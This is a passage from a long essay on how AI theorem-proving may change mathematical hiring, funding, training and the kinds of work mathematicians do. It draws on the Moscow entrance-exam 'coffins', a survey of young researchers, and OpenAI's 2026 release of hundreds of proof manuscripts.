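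Kontorovich says that for thousands of years good mathematical writing was almost perfect evidence of understanding. He allows for exceptions such as l'Hôpital, whose rule in calculus is really Bernoulli's. In the imagined world, writing is no evidence of understanding, so one of the main ways left to demonstrate it is to explain the mathematics aloud and answer questions coherently. He suggests a lecture to experts, who then ask the most penetrating questions they can, but he still wants candidates to publish. Neither man thinks AI has reached this stage, so papers should still have some value as evidence for now.

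Koberda then raises the problem of fairness. He says there will be fewer posts than qualified candidates, and that a committee relying on oral performance may reward native speakers for their eloquence. In his essay on graduate training, he notes that personality, disability and discomfort under pressure can also distort an oral examination. Kontorovich agrees and mentions confidence, attractiveness and social ease, but does not see how to eliminate such advantages completely. Koberda admits that he has no good fix beyond "vague suggestions" such as transparent standards and multiple evaluators.

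In the American data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White candidates scored higher on average than Black candidates on every method in the table above that has a reported difference. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews, 0.32 in unstructured ones and 0.67 in work sample tests. A gap does not prove that a method is biased, and these data don't cover accents or disability, but they do suggest that adding structure need not make interviews less fair. A department could also send its main questions in advance, let candidates use a blackboard or written notes, and offer extra time.

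Kontorovich expects competition to discourage abuse, because a department that selects for height or the right regional accent will eventually fall in the rankings. But rankings change slowly, and they depend partly on the prestige that Koberda wants to keep in check.

### The Moscow entrance examinations

In the 1970s, the mathematics department of Moscow State University, the most prestigious in Russia, was trying to keep out Jewish applicants and others it considered undesirable. One method was the oral entrance examination. Khovanova and Radul (2011) write in *Jewish Problems* that examiners gave these applicants a different set of problems, which students called "coffins". *Quantum Tunneling*, which includes recollections of the physicist Misha Marinov, adds that the university put such applicants in special groups.

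A good coffin had a short solution that was very hard to find. In one, the applicant had to say which is larger, log₂ 3 or log₃ 5. The solution compares both numbers with 3/2. Since 3² = 9 is greater than 2³ = 8, log₂ 3 is greater than 3/2. Since 5² = 25 is less than 3³ = 27, log₃ 5 is less than 3/2. So log₂ 3 is larger. Having such a short solution protected the university, because if a rejected applicant appealed, the examiners could produce two lines of school mathematics that the applicant had failed to find.

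Khovanova saw the problems in the summer of 1975, at a camp where the Soviet team was preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Valera Senderov, a teacher at one of Moscow's best mathematical schools, had collected them with friends and wanted solutions so that he could train applicants. The eight best students in the country had the list for a month and solved half of it, although they had other work to do. Khovanova later learned that some coffins had no elementary solution and that others were deliberately ambiguous or started from impossible assumptions.

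The examiners also kept asking until the applicant failed to solve a problem, and one failure was enough. Suppose an applicant can solve 80% of the problems, and success on one does not affect the next. The chance of solving three in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance of solving ten in a row is about 11%. An examiner who decides when to stop can therefore fail almost anyone without asking an unfair question.

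This was deliberate discrimination, whereas most bias in a modern hiring committee is probably unintended. But a free conversation gives an interviewer much the same powers. The interviewer might give one candidate an easier question and a hint, and another a harder question and no help. Afterwards the committee may remember only that the second candidate struggled. Because each conversation covers different mathematics, nobody can easily tell whether the questions were equally hard.

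A few simple rules would have made the Moscow method much harder to use. Examiners could have drawn problems at random from a common pool, asked everyone the same number, and published the problems afterwards. Outside mathematicians could have heard appeals and had the power to rule on whether a problem was too hard, as well as whether it had a solution. Comparing pass rates between groups of applicants would have exposed the pattern. Most of these rules can be adapted to hiring. A department can limit the time and the number of main questions, keep a written record of questions and hints, and ask someone from another university to sit in. The rules work only if somebody outside the committee can enforce them, because the people who ran the Moscow examinations did not want a fair result.

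The university's standing did not protect the applicants, although Kontorovich's argument about rankings gives reason to hope it would. The case does not refute him, because a Soviet state university did not compete for students and staff as an American one does. But it shows that a department can turn talented people away and remain prestigious, at least for years.

Papers gave some of the excluded another way in, because a proof stays valid whatever an examiner thinks of its author. According to the *Obituary of Alexander Gordon* (2019), 39 Jewish students whose advisers had recommended them for the PhD in 1969 got Cs in an examination on the history of the Communist Party, and the university did not admit them. Gordon graduated from Moscow State with high honours the following year and took a day job, but he kept attending research seminars at the university. He proved most of his best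 results in his spare time and defended a dissertation in 1988.

That protection weakens when readers suspect that an unknown author's theorem came from a machine. A well-known professor can vouch for their own student, but an outsider may have only the paper. Departments could reduce the harm by talking briefly with any applicant who has a strong result, whatever their university or letters. This is another reason to hold these conversations before drawing up the shortlist.

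### Changing the rules during a career

In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a PhD student at Cornell, asks departments to state, starting with the current year's job advertisements, which activities they think will remain valuable as AI improves, and then to give those activities real weight. Harlev leaves the choice to each department and expects a consensus to emerge as they learn from experience. Announcing criteria before people apply would also partly meet Koberda's call for transparent standards.

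Harlev gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that monthly mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv have almost doubled since 2025 in the fields AI has affected most, and referees will not be able to keep up if this continues. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves everybody worse off. If two equally matched candidates for one job both take time to understand and explain their results, each has an even chance. If one hurries out more papers, that candidate wins. If both hurry, their chances are even again, but they have written worse papers and understand them less.

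Harlev used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then spent three weeks with an adviser refining the proof until its main idea was clear. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. A committee that considered only who published first would have seen those weeks as a risk, but they would have helped in a serious interview because they gave Harlev more to explain.

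One department cannot remove the dilemma alone, because a candidate who applies to 60 departments will keep writing papers for the 59 that still count them. But the first department to change can benefit, since it may recognize good people whom the others overlook. This supports Harlev's advice not to wait.

The day after the blog Proofs and Prompts summarized *Mathematics of the Future*, it published a post whose title is an objection, *The Rules Cannot Change Only for Young Mathematicians* (2026). The objection applies to Etingof and Gerovitch's proposals if departments use them only for new appointments. Senior mathematicians would keep the posts and prizes they won with theorems, but would judge younger people by qualities they were never tested on themselves. A doctoral student who spent five years on one hard proof, on an adviser's recommendation, cannot go back and spend those years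 on breadth and exposition.

Young mathematicians are already anxious about jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reported that 76.3% of respondents expected academic positions to become harder to get. People who answered a survey about AI may be more worried than their colleagues, but they would also be the first affected by a sudden change in hiring criteria.

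Departments could ease the transition by accepting either kind of evidence for a few years. A candidate with a long, difficult proof could then explain it, and a candidate with fewer results could get credit for exposition or for making sense of other people's work. Departments would also have to apply the new criteria to promotions, grants and prizes. Otherwise an assistant professor hired for understanding and conversation would come up for tenure about six years later before a committee that still judged them by which theorems they had been the first to prove.

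## Will society still pay for mathematicians?

New hiring criteria matter only if departments still have posts to fill, which Etingof and Gerovitch admit depends mostly on people outside mathematics. They think nobody can predict the job market far ahead and that professionals in every field face the same uncertainty, but they expect mathematicians to fare relatively well. In their long text, they give seven reasons for continued demand and then argue for keeping experts in reserve.

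In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) asks whether society needs mathematics and, separately, whether it needs mathematicians. It clearly needs mathematics, since almost every technology and every scientific degree uses it. It is less clear whether society needs mathematicians, and employers, not mathematicians, will decide. Mordecki recalls the learned scribes who copied books by hand in the Middle Ages. Their trade had begun to disappear within a few decades of Gutenberg's printing press, even as books multiplied. Mathematics could likewise spread while mathematicians have less work.

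### If AI surpasses people at every research task

Etingof and Gerovitch's first reason is that people are needed to choose questions. This reason is weaker if AI learns to choose better, as they concede it may, because a funder who wants the best research programme could then ask the AI. They also point out that society has long paid for pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge, and they expect this to continue. But a government that only wanted more theorems could spend the same money on computing. Both reasons hold only if the public wants people to understand mathematics, rather than just wanting the results.

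The case for paying mathematicians then depends entirely on the cultural role that Etingof and Gerovitch call irreducibly human. No advance in AI can refute this argument, because it doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. But it leaves open how many people society would pay. In Mordecki's view, chess lost its aura and became just a game when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People still enjoy watching the best players, but only a few make a living that way.

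Demand for mathematicians in applied work is more at risk. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematics to find many new uses, and say that PhDs who leave universities have had excellent job prospects because they can analyse problems and think critically. Employers will still need those skills, but they may be able to buy them more cheaply. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, cites the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who finds that once AI can do all human work, wages become tied to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a machine can do an analysis for $50, an employer has little reason to pay a person $5,000 for it.

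AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, may be an exception, because a regulator may prefer to have people check an AI system rather than trust a similar system to do it. Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who joined OpenAI's safety team, thinks mathematicians can help prove that groups of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). But people can check such proofs only as long as they can follow them, and safety jobs at AI companies do not keep university departments open.

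Teaching is probably the largest source of demand for mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch expect students to keep wanting human teachers because people are social. They point out that universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent online texts and lectures for years and AI tutors more recently. This is fair evidence, but most of it comes from texts and lectures, which can't answer a student's questions.

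Nearly every science and engineering degree begins with calculus and linear algebra. Mordecki asks whether an engineer with an AI assistant could learn enough to notice wrong results without learning to compute areas and derivatives. If engineering faculties decide this is possible, they may drop the courses, even if students like their teachers. A university could also keep the courses but hire people only to teach, with no time for research. Mordecki argues that people must do research to understand mathematics deeply and pass it on. That is plausible for doctoral training, but many lecturers teach first-year calculus well without doing research.

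Donors have endowed what Etingof and Gerovitch call a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and universities generally cannot use that money for anything else. Those posts should survive almost any advance in AI, but their number is fixed, and most are presumably at rich universities. Etingof and Gerovitch also count on inertia in education, but this can only delay a decline. A university that doesn't replace retiring professors can close a department over thirty years without dismissing anyone.

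### Where new PhDs go

Permanent posts were scarce before AI could do mathematical research. The table covers people who received PhDs from American universities in 2024 and reported their plans. Its data come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. The figures in the last two columns are products of the published percentages and include people who also appear under "other definite job".

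| Field | PhDs | Postdoc | Other definite job | Still looking | Tenure-track post | Job in industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 811 | 41% | 27% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Applied mathematics | 425 | 34% | 38% | 26% | 6% | 22% |
| Statistics | 597 | 23% | 53% | 22% | 10% | 30% |

Only about one in twenty new mathematics PhDs went straight to a job that could become permanent. More get one eventually, since most start with a postdoc. But 65% of those who took a university job other than a postdoc were not on the tenure track, so teaching already supports many mathematicians without giving them the research career they trained for.

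The figures also qualify what Etingof and Gerovitch say about work outside universities. New statisticians were about four times as likely as new mathematicians to have a job in industry, which suggests that employers pay most readily for mathematical training when it comes with practice in handling data. This doesn't refute their claim, because many mathematicians look for industry jobs only after a postdoc or two, and some of those still looking will have found good ones within months.

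### Public money

American mathematicians depend heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research. They need little equipment, so the money goes to conferences, workshops, research institutes, and stipends for postdocs and other young researchers, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. Cuts therefore fall largely on people who do not yet have permanent jobs. In May 2025 the NSF cancelled its funding for a symposium of the Association for Women in Mathematics four business days before it began. The American Mathematical Society then offered $1 million in grants to programmes that had lost federal money or were still waiting for it.

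The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by nearly 55%, to $4 billion, for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, Scientific American reported. The part of the agency that funds mathematics would lose 67% of its budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. Across all subjects, the NSF would award 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025. The average grant would be 14% larger, so the total awarded would be about 41% of the 2025 level.

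Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026 and may do so again. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, and legislators have not settled the final figures, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. But the NSF does not always spend what Congress gives it. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, citing The Hill and the *New York Times*, reports that the NSF has not distributed $1.4 billion for 2026, a fifth of its research budget. Two unnamed sources said the administration wanted to direct the money to other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. An NSF spokesperson said the agency had moved it to its own priorities, in line with the administration's.

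AI's success in mathematics did not cause these proposals, which would cut engineering by 75% and biology by 72%, both more than mathematics. But that success does give officials a new justification. In their interviews with Understanding AI, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. One young mathematician imagined an administrator choosing between hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year and giving a professor $2,000 of AI use. The administrator only has to believe that the AI is as good as the postdoc, so funding could fall well before AI surpasses people at everything.

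### The intellectual reserve

Etingof and Gerovitch's last argument does not require mathematicians to be useful every day. They call the mathematical community an "intellectual reserve", meaning a standing supply of experts for needs that nobody can foresee. Their reasoning in the short version goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict which kinds of expertise society will need most.
2. Experts need years of training, research and life in a professional community, so society cannot produce them on demand.
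3. Experts stay at the frontier only by constant practice.
4. Society should therefore support a community of practising mathematicians at all times.

Etingof and Gerovitch compare this with fire departments. A town pays its firefighters on days without fires because it can't recruit and train a crew while a house is burning. The comparison fits the need for training and practice well. Firefighters drill on fires they lit themselves, and mathematicians could similarly stay in practice partly by working on problems AI has already solved.

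But a town keeps firefighters because nothing else puts out its fires, so the argument also needs the premise that people could do something in a mathematical emergency that the available AI could not. That might be true if a company withheld its best model, as OpenAI did with the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, or if people had reason to doubt a model's answer and needed to check it themselves. A reserve of mathematicians could also have some value without an emergency, because it would help preserve the epistemic self-government that Hadari and Koberda discuss.

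Even with this premise, Etingof and Gerovitch's argument does not determine how large the reserve should be. A country that wants 50 experts in each of 60 areas of mathematics needs 3,000. If each serves for 30 years, it must replace 100 a year, about an eighth of the 811 new mathematics PhDs in the table. With 400 experts in each area, it would have to replace 800 a year, which would take nearly all the new PhDs. A fire department can plan from records of past fires and the time it takes to reach them, but nobody has such records for unforeseen mathematical needs.

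The right size for the profession also depends on what mathematicians' work becomes. In early August 2026, about 40 people met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for mathematicians, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described several possibilities. In one, mathematics becomes like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on a common problem. In another, it becomes like museum curation, with people selecting from what AI discovers. The profession would probably be much smaller if mathematicians became curators.

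The argument also doesn't establish who would pay. A town taxes its own residents for a fire department that protects them, but mathematical expertise helps people everywhere, so each university or country can hope that others will maintain it, and too few may do so. At the same meeting, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to support human experts, and their expertise disappears. He considers this unlikely but thinks mathematicians need to act urgently to prevent it.

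### A duty to future generations

Hadari and Koberda defend human mathematics without assuming that it will ever be useful in an emergency. They intend their argument to apply even in the extreme future described earlier, where what they call a "solved axiom" holds. They base it mainly on the duty to give future generations the chance to take part in intellectual life.

Each generation has to deliberately pass that chance on to the next, because people learn to do mathematics through something like an apprenticeship. A library cannot replace this apprenticeship, because it preserves theorems but not the ability to work with them. Hadari and Koberda observe that AI differs from earlier tools because it can perform the tasks through which people became experts. If the human tradition died out, nobody could assume that AI would restore it.

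This gives a strong reason for caution, because a government can close more departments later but may be unable to rebuild those it has closed. But it supports opportunities to learn mathematics more directly than it supports salaries. Hadari and Koberda say that their duty does not require the present journals, departments or rewards. Amateurs could keep some of the tradition alive in clubs and evening seminars, as they do with many crafts. However, an apprentice in advanced mathematics needs a teacher with years of training, and few people could acquire or pass on such training without being paid.

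### Tsimerman and the missing apprentices

Tsimerman has already stopped taking graduate students. He worries that a conventional research project would prepare them for a career that may not exist. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. A student who began a five-year PhD that autumn would finish in 2031, about three years after the date he predicts.

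Many mathematicians expect to stay ahead of AI, as they did when computers took over calculation. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in a 2014 book that mathematicians would reclassify any research that machines could do as "computation". Tsimerman thinks people have revised their claims about AI's limits too often for this to be reassuring. He told Understanding AI that people first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but never do research. The proofs of September and November 2026 make his forecast more credible than it was in July.

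Still, there could be reasons to train mathematicians even if AI surpasses them. Tsimerman loves solving hard problems and being first, the parts of the subject AI threatens most. A student who mainly wants to understand mathematics or teach it has less to lose. His decision may protect students from a bad investment, but if many advisers did the same, the apprenticeship would break down even if the forecast proved wrong.

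Young mathematicians also have doubts about staying in academia. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, by three MIT researchers, surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in the United States and in pure mathematics. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, 69.9% said the probability that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen.

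Most respondents expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, while 6.9% expected it to make them easier to get. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though few had decided to do so. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Money was one of several worries. Some disliked mathematics that relies heavily on AI and would rather leave than practise it. One thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because society would need more people to keep up with AI.

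The organizers warn against treating the survey as rigorous science. They began with MIT students, then asked colleagues elsewhere to forward a Google form, which also spread through conference group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw the form but didn't answer it. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its several hundred manuscripts on 6 October, so opinion may have become gloomier since then.

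The question behind the 69.9% figure also measured the direction of change but not its size. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 60% to 10%. Intentions reported during a few alarming weeks are not enough to conclude that the field is dying, though The Algorithmic Bridge treats the result as a sign of that. But a department that wants to keep a reserve of experts should take the result seriously. The people most likely to leave may be those with the best offers elsewhere, and most who leave will be hard to bring back.

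### A New Deal for mathematics

In *It Is Time for a New Deal for Mathematics*, Guillen (2026) complains that mathematicians have written a great deal about their feelings and little about their material interests. Guillen agrees with Etingof and Gerovitch that the profession overvalues paper counts, prizes and famous problems. But Etingof and Gerovitch concentrate on how departments evaluate people, while Guillen asks who owns the wealth that mathematics helps to create.

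The essay traces the present arrangement to Vannevar Bush, an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt who helped conceive the NSF. Under Bush's plan, the government pays universities for basic research, and industry is free to develop the results. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted the government to own any patent from research it had funded. Bush opposed this and won. An NSF grant later supported Larry Page and Sergey Brin while they developed the ranking method behind Google, and AI companies now use statistics, optimization and other mathematics that public money helped develop. Guillen argues that the companies have taken the benefits, while mathematicians and the public have lost any say in how the companies use the ideas.

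Guillen suggests several ways to get some of the money back. The public could own part of any company that relies on federally funded research, or the government could charge such companies a licence fee or levy a special tax on large technology firms. Individual AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, many times the NSF's budget, so a small levy would raise a lot of money, such as $400 million from one per cent of $40 billion.

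This begins to answer the question that the intellectual reserve leaves open. A tax looks more practical than a licence fee, because nobody owns a published theorem and a court would struggle to decide which company had relied on which grant. But the revenue would reach mathematicians only if legislators chose to spend it on them, and they are still arguing about the existing budget. Guillen concedes that nobody has produced a plan that is both realistic and complete.

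Guillen also argues that mathematicians can offer something in return, because as more people use LLMs, the public will need experts who can explain, predict and help control them without working for the companies that sell them. Etingof and Gerovitch make the same point about AI safety, except that here the public would be the employer. This is probably the easiest case for mathematicians to make to taxpayers. Mordecki makes the related proposals that departments teach the mathematics of AI and run their own LLMs, independent of commercial models.

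Mathematicians have begun to organize, though not mainly over pay. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency", and another 500 mathematicians later endorsed their letter. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that the society held a conference on 29 October, attended by about 300 people in person and 700 online. The letter was mostly about AI's danger to humanity. A campaign for more university posts would probably attract less public sympathy.

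### Advice for young mathematicians

Etingof and Gerovitch advise young mathematicians to accept uncertainty and build skills that will be useful in many possible futures, instead of planning their lives around forecasts about AI. This is reasonable, since Tsimerman and Deng, who received Fields Medals in the same week, disagree about what will happen. But a student still has to decide by a deadline whether to start a PhD, and accepting uncertainty should include preparing for bad outcomes. Judging by the figures for 2024, one modest precaution is to learn some statistics or applied mathematics alongside a purer subject. This is only a partial hedge, because AI may reduce demand for those skills too.

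They also tell students to learn broadly and deeply, resist early specialization, master at least some subjects and follow their hearts. Breadth makes it easier to change fields, and a reserve of experts would need mastery. But many hiring committees still look for one outstanding theorem, so a student who spends two years exploring may finish with a weaker application than a classmate who specialized at once. The advice to follow their hearts is safer for students who would consider their PhD years well spent even if no academic job came afterwards.

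Their advice to put collaboration ahead of competition is good for mathematics but can hurt the person who follows it. Radar Digital reports that some survey respondents had stopped publicizing unfinished work because they feared that colleagues would give the problems to an AI model. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* describes a research group that had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI and presented its progress to a visiting graduate student. Without telling anyone beforehand, the student asked an AI model for a proof and later sent it to the head of the group. Students can collaborate more safely if everyone agrees, before sharing a problem, whether anyone may give it to an AI and who will get credit for the answer.

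## What will mathematicians do if machines prove most theorems?

Etingof and Gerovitch foresee four kinds of work for mathematicians if universities keep paying them. Mathematicians will explore well beyond their current narrow specialties. They will interpret results produced by AI so that other people can understand and use them. They will use AI for a "big cleanup" of the existing literature. And they will publish in new forms, such as recorded talks, interactive companions to papers, and papers that work as virtual agents and answer readers' questions.

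Baker similarly expects mathematicians to become "facilitators and curators of knowledge". Etingof and Gerovitch expect people to keep proving theorems too, although that is not on the list. They reason that any library of results is finite while mathematics is infinite, so people will always have something to contribute.

### A finite library

The word "library" recalls Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel", which Daniel Litt also invoked in the title of his February 2026 essay, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel". Borges's library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each book therefore has 1,312,000 characters, and there are 25^1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library contains a correct proof of every theorem whose proof fits into one volume, along with countless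 near-copies that a single wrong symbol has ruined. The librarians have all these proofs but know almost no mathematics, because they can't find or recognize the correct ones.

A proof checker such as Lean could reject the faulty proofs, but most of what remained would be true statements that interest nobody. Somebody would have to find the few worth reading and work out what they mean. The image is a good argument for the need for interpreters, but a weaker one for the claim that people will keep contributing theorems of their own.

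That claim's premise is correct, since removing finitely many theorems from an infinite supply leaves infinitely many. But it does not follow that a person will prove any of them before a machine does. If a mathematician needs a year for each new theorem and an AI model needs an afternoon, infinitely many theorems will always remain unproved, yet the model could prove whichever one the mathematician picks by the same evening. The mathematician gets there first only if nobody runs the model on that theorem. This may happen often, because computing costs money and nobody will run a model on every conceivable question, but the questions left out will tend to be the ones that few people care about.

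Baker also argues that there will always be problems that even the best AI system cannot solve, and calls this "in some sense" a theorem of Gödel. Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms includes basic arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some true statements cannot be proved in that system. A person who reasons from the same axioms faces the same limit, so the theorem does not imply that people can solve problems that AI cannot. Baker's notebooks are better evidence, at least for September 2026. They contained dozens of problems that the public models could not solve, and Baker expected to be able to invent harder ones.

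People with similar models seem to be solving the same problems, even though the supply of questions is infinite. Litt (2026) points out in *The End of Mathematics* that three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige's almost simultaneously, with very similar arguments, and that two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. After Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model replicated the counterexample, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results.

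So whether AI widens the research landscape depends mostly on how much it helps people who want to leave their own field, and it probably does help them. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances in the plane used algebraic number theory, which few discrete geometers know, but a model can explain the background to anyone who wants to follow the proof. Baker reports that AI has helped him better understand mathematical ideas that interest him.

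Hadari and Koberda propose a more unusual project called natural mathematics. Researchers would set up several communities of AI agents with different starting concepts, abilities and standards, and compare the mathematics each one develops. One community might start without the concept of a group. If its agents soon invented something equivalent, the concept would look hard to avoid, and if they never did, it might owe more to accidents of human history. Current models have learned from human mathematics, so keeping a concept from them would be difficult. But mathematicians doing this work would be studying the machines, so they would not need to outperform them.

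### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, more than interpreters could handle. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

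A famous result of 1970 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of the papers extends this result to solutions in fractions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new papers from the same release, so anyone checking it has to check those as well.

Such dependence caused trouble within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had borrowed. OpenAI also repaired or clarified fourteen other papers, and 719 manuscripts remained, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

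About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization in October, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the same figure at the end of November. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the majority that have not been checked in Lean. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems.

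Nobody seems to have counted how many of the results people understand, and early reports were discouraging. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He understood so little of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, saying that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

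By a rough calculation, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing at three hours each, or a month and a half for a single ChatGPT Pro session, not counting failed attempts. A mathematician who needed one month to understand each manuscript would need 60 years for 719 manuscripts. For most of the subject's history, proofs were scarce enough that mathematicians could hope to read the important ones in their own field. Now there are far more proofs than they have time to read. Interpreters will have to leave most of this work undone, so much of their skill will lie in choosing what to read.

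The release also bears on the idea that people will remain contributors. The model failed on more than 3,600 problems, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish them. They would be the most useful ones for mathematicians seeking problems to work on. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions the model answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspect the model posed them itself. If they are right, people are no longer needed to pose every question. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

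### What the Riemann certificate supplied

The most striking theorem in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from its predicted value. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all have real part 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip that narrow with height. OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8.

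This limits the error in counting primes to roughly x^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis (RH) would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 10²¹ and 10¹². Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who described the October theorem as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 45 days later. Their proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, so it implies OpenAI's theorem. Anyone who had spent those weeks mastering OpenAI's 199-page paper to use its theorem could now use a much stronger one. The OpenAI paper may still be worth reading for its method, which includes a new sieve (a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of various primes). An interpreter who explains ideas is therefore less likely to become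 obsolete in this way than one who reports results.

Certifying the November proof was quick because nobody had to read its 17 million lines. People only had to check the final statement and the definitions behind it, and Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function that mathematicians trusted. The certificate was useful at once because many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and their authors could delete that clause without knowing anything about the proof.

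For someone who wants to understand the proof, its length matters more. At a made-up pace of 100 lines an hour, a person working full time would need about 85 years to read 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, would take 19 weeks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran separate computer checks, confirmed both versions. Reading the shorter one would be gruelling but possible, though the Lean code doesn't mark which steps are routine and which are central.

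An expert would want an explanation of a proof to answer particular questions. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares the zeta function's symmetry but has zeros off the centre line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use some property that their function lacks. The obvious candidate is the Euler product, a formula that builds the zeta function out of the primes. An expert would ask where and how the proof uses it. Certification establishes that there is an answer, but an interpreter has to find it. A mathematician who knows the answer can judge which other functions the method might handle.

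### Who will do the interpreting?

Two other proofs suggest that this job is harder than reading the paper that accompanies the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript does not correspond to the Lean code released with it. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, anyone who read the manuscript would have been studying an argument that nobody had certified.

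OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Five physicists the company had convened accepted the proof on 10 November, after comparing its roughly one million lines of Lean with the problem. They also had a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

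The official description of the Millennium problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post from Columbia University's mathematics site, argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Lean cannot settle this, because both sides accept the code but disagree about what the problem asks for, which is a question of interpretation that needs expert judgment.

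The same post also gives a reason to doubt that people will do most of the interpreting. Within hours of the code's release, other groups had set AI agents to work on it and were publishing the agents' explanations. If machines write good explanations, people will have less of that to do. But an explanation that no person reads adds nothing to human understanding, so people cannot delegate the work of understanding it, or whatever teaching they do afterwards.

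### Litt's stalled future

Etingof and Gerovitch expect people to do this willingly and to find the growth of mathematical knowledge "thrilling". Litt's August essay, based on his talk at OpenAI, describes a future in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics but progress stalls anyway. Litt is an optimist and says his story is not a prediction. He wanted to work out what might happen if certain existing trends continued.

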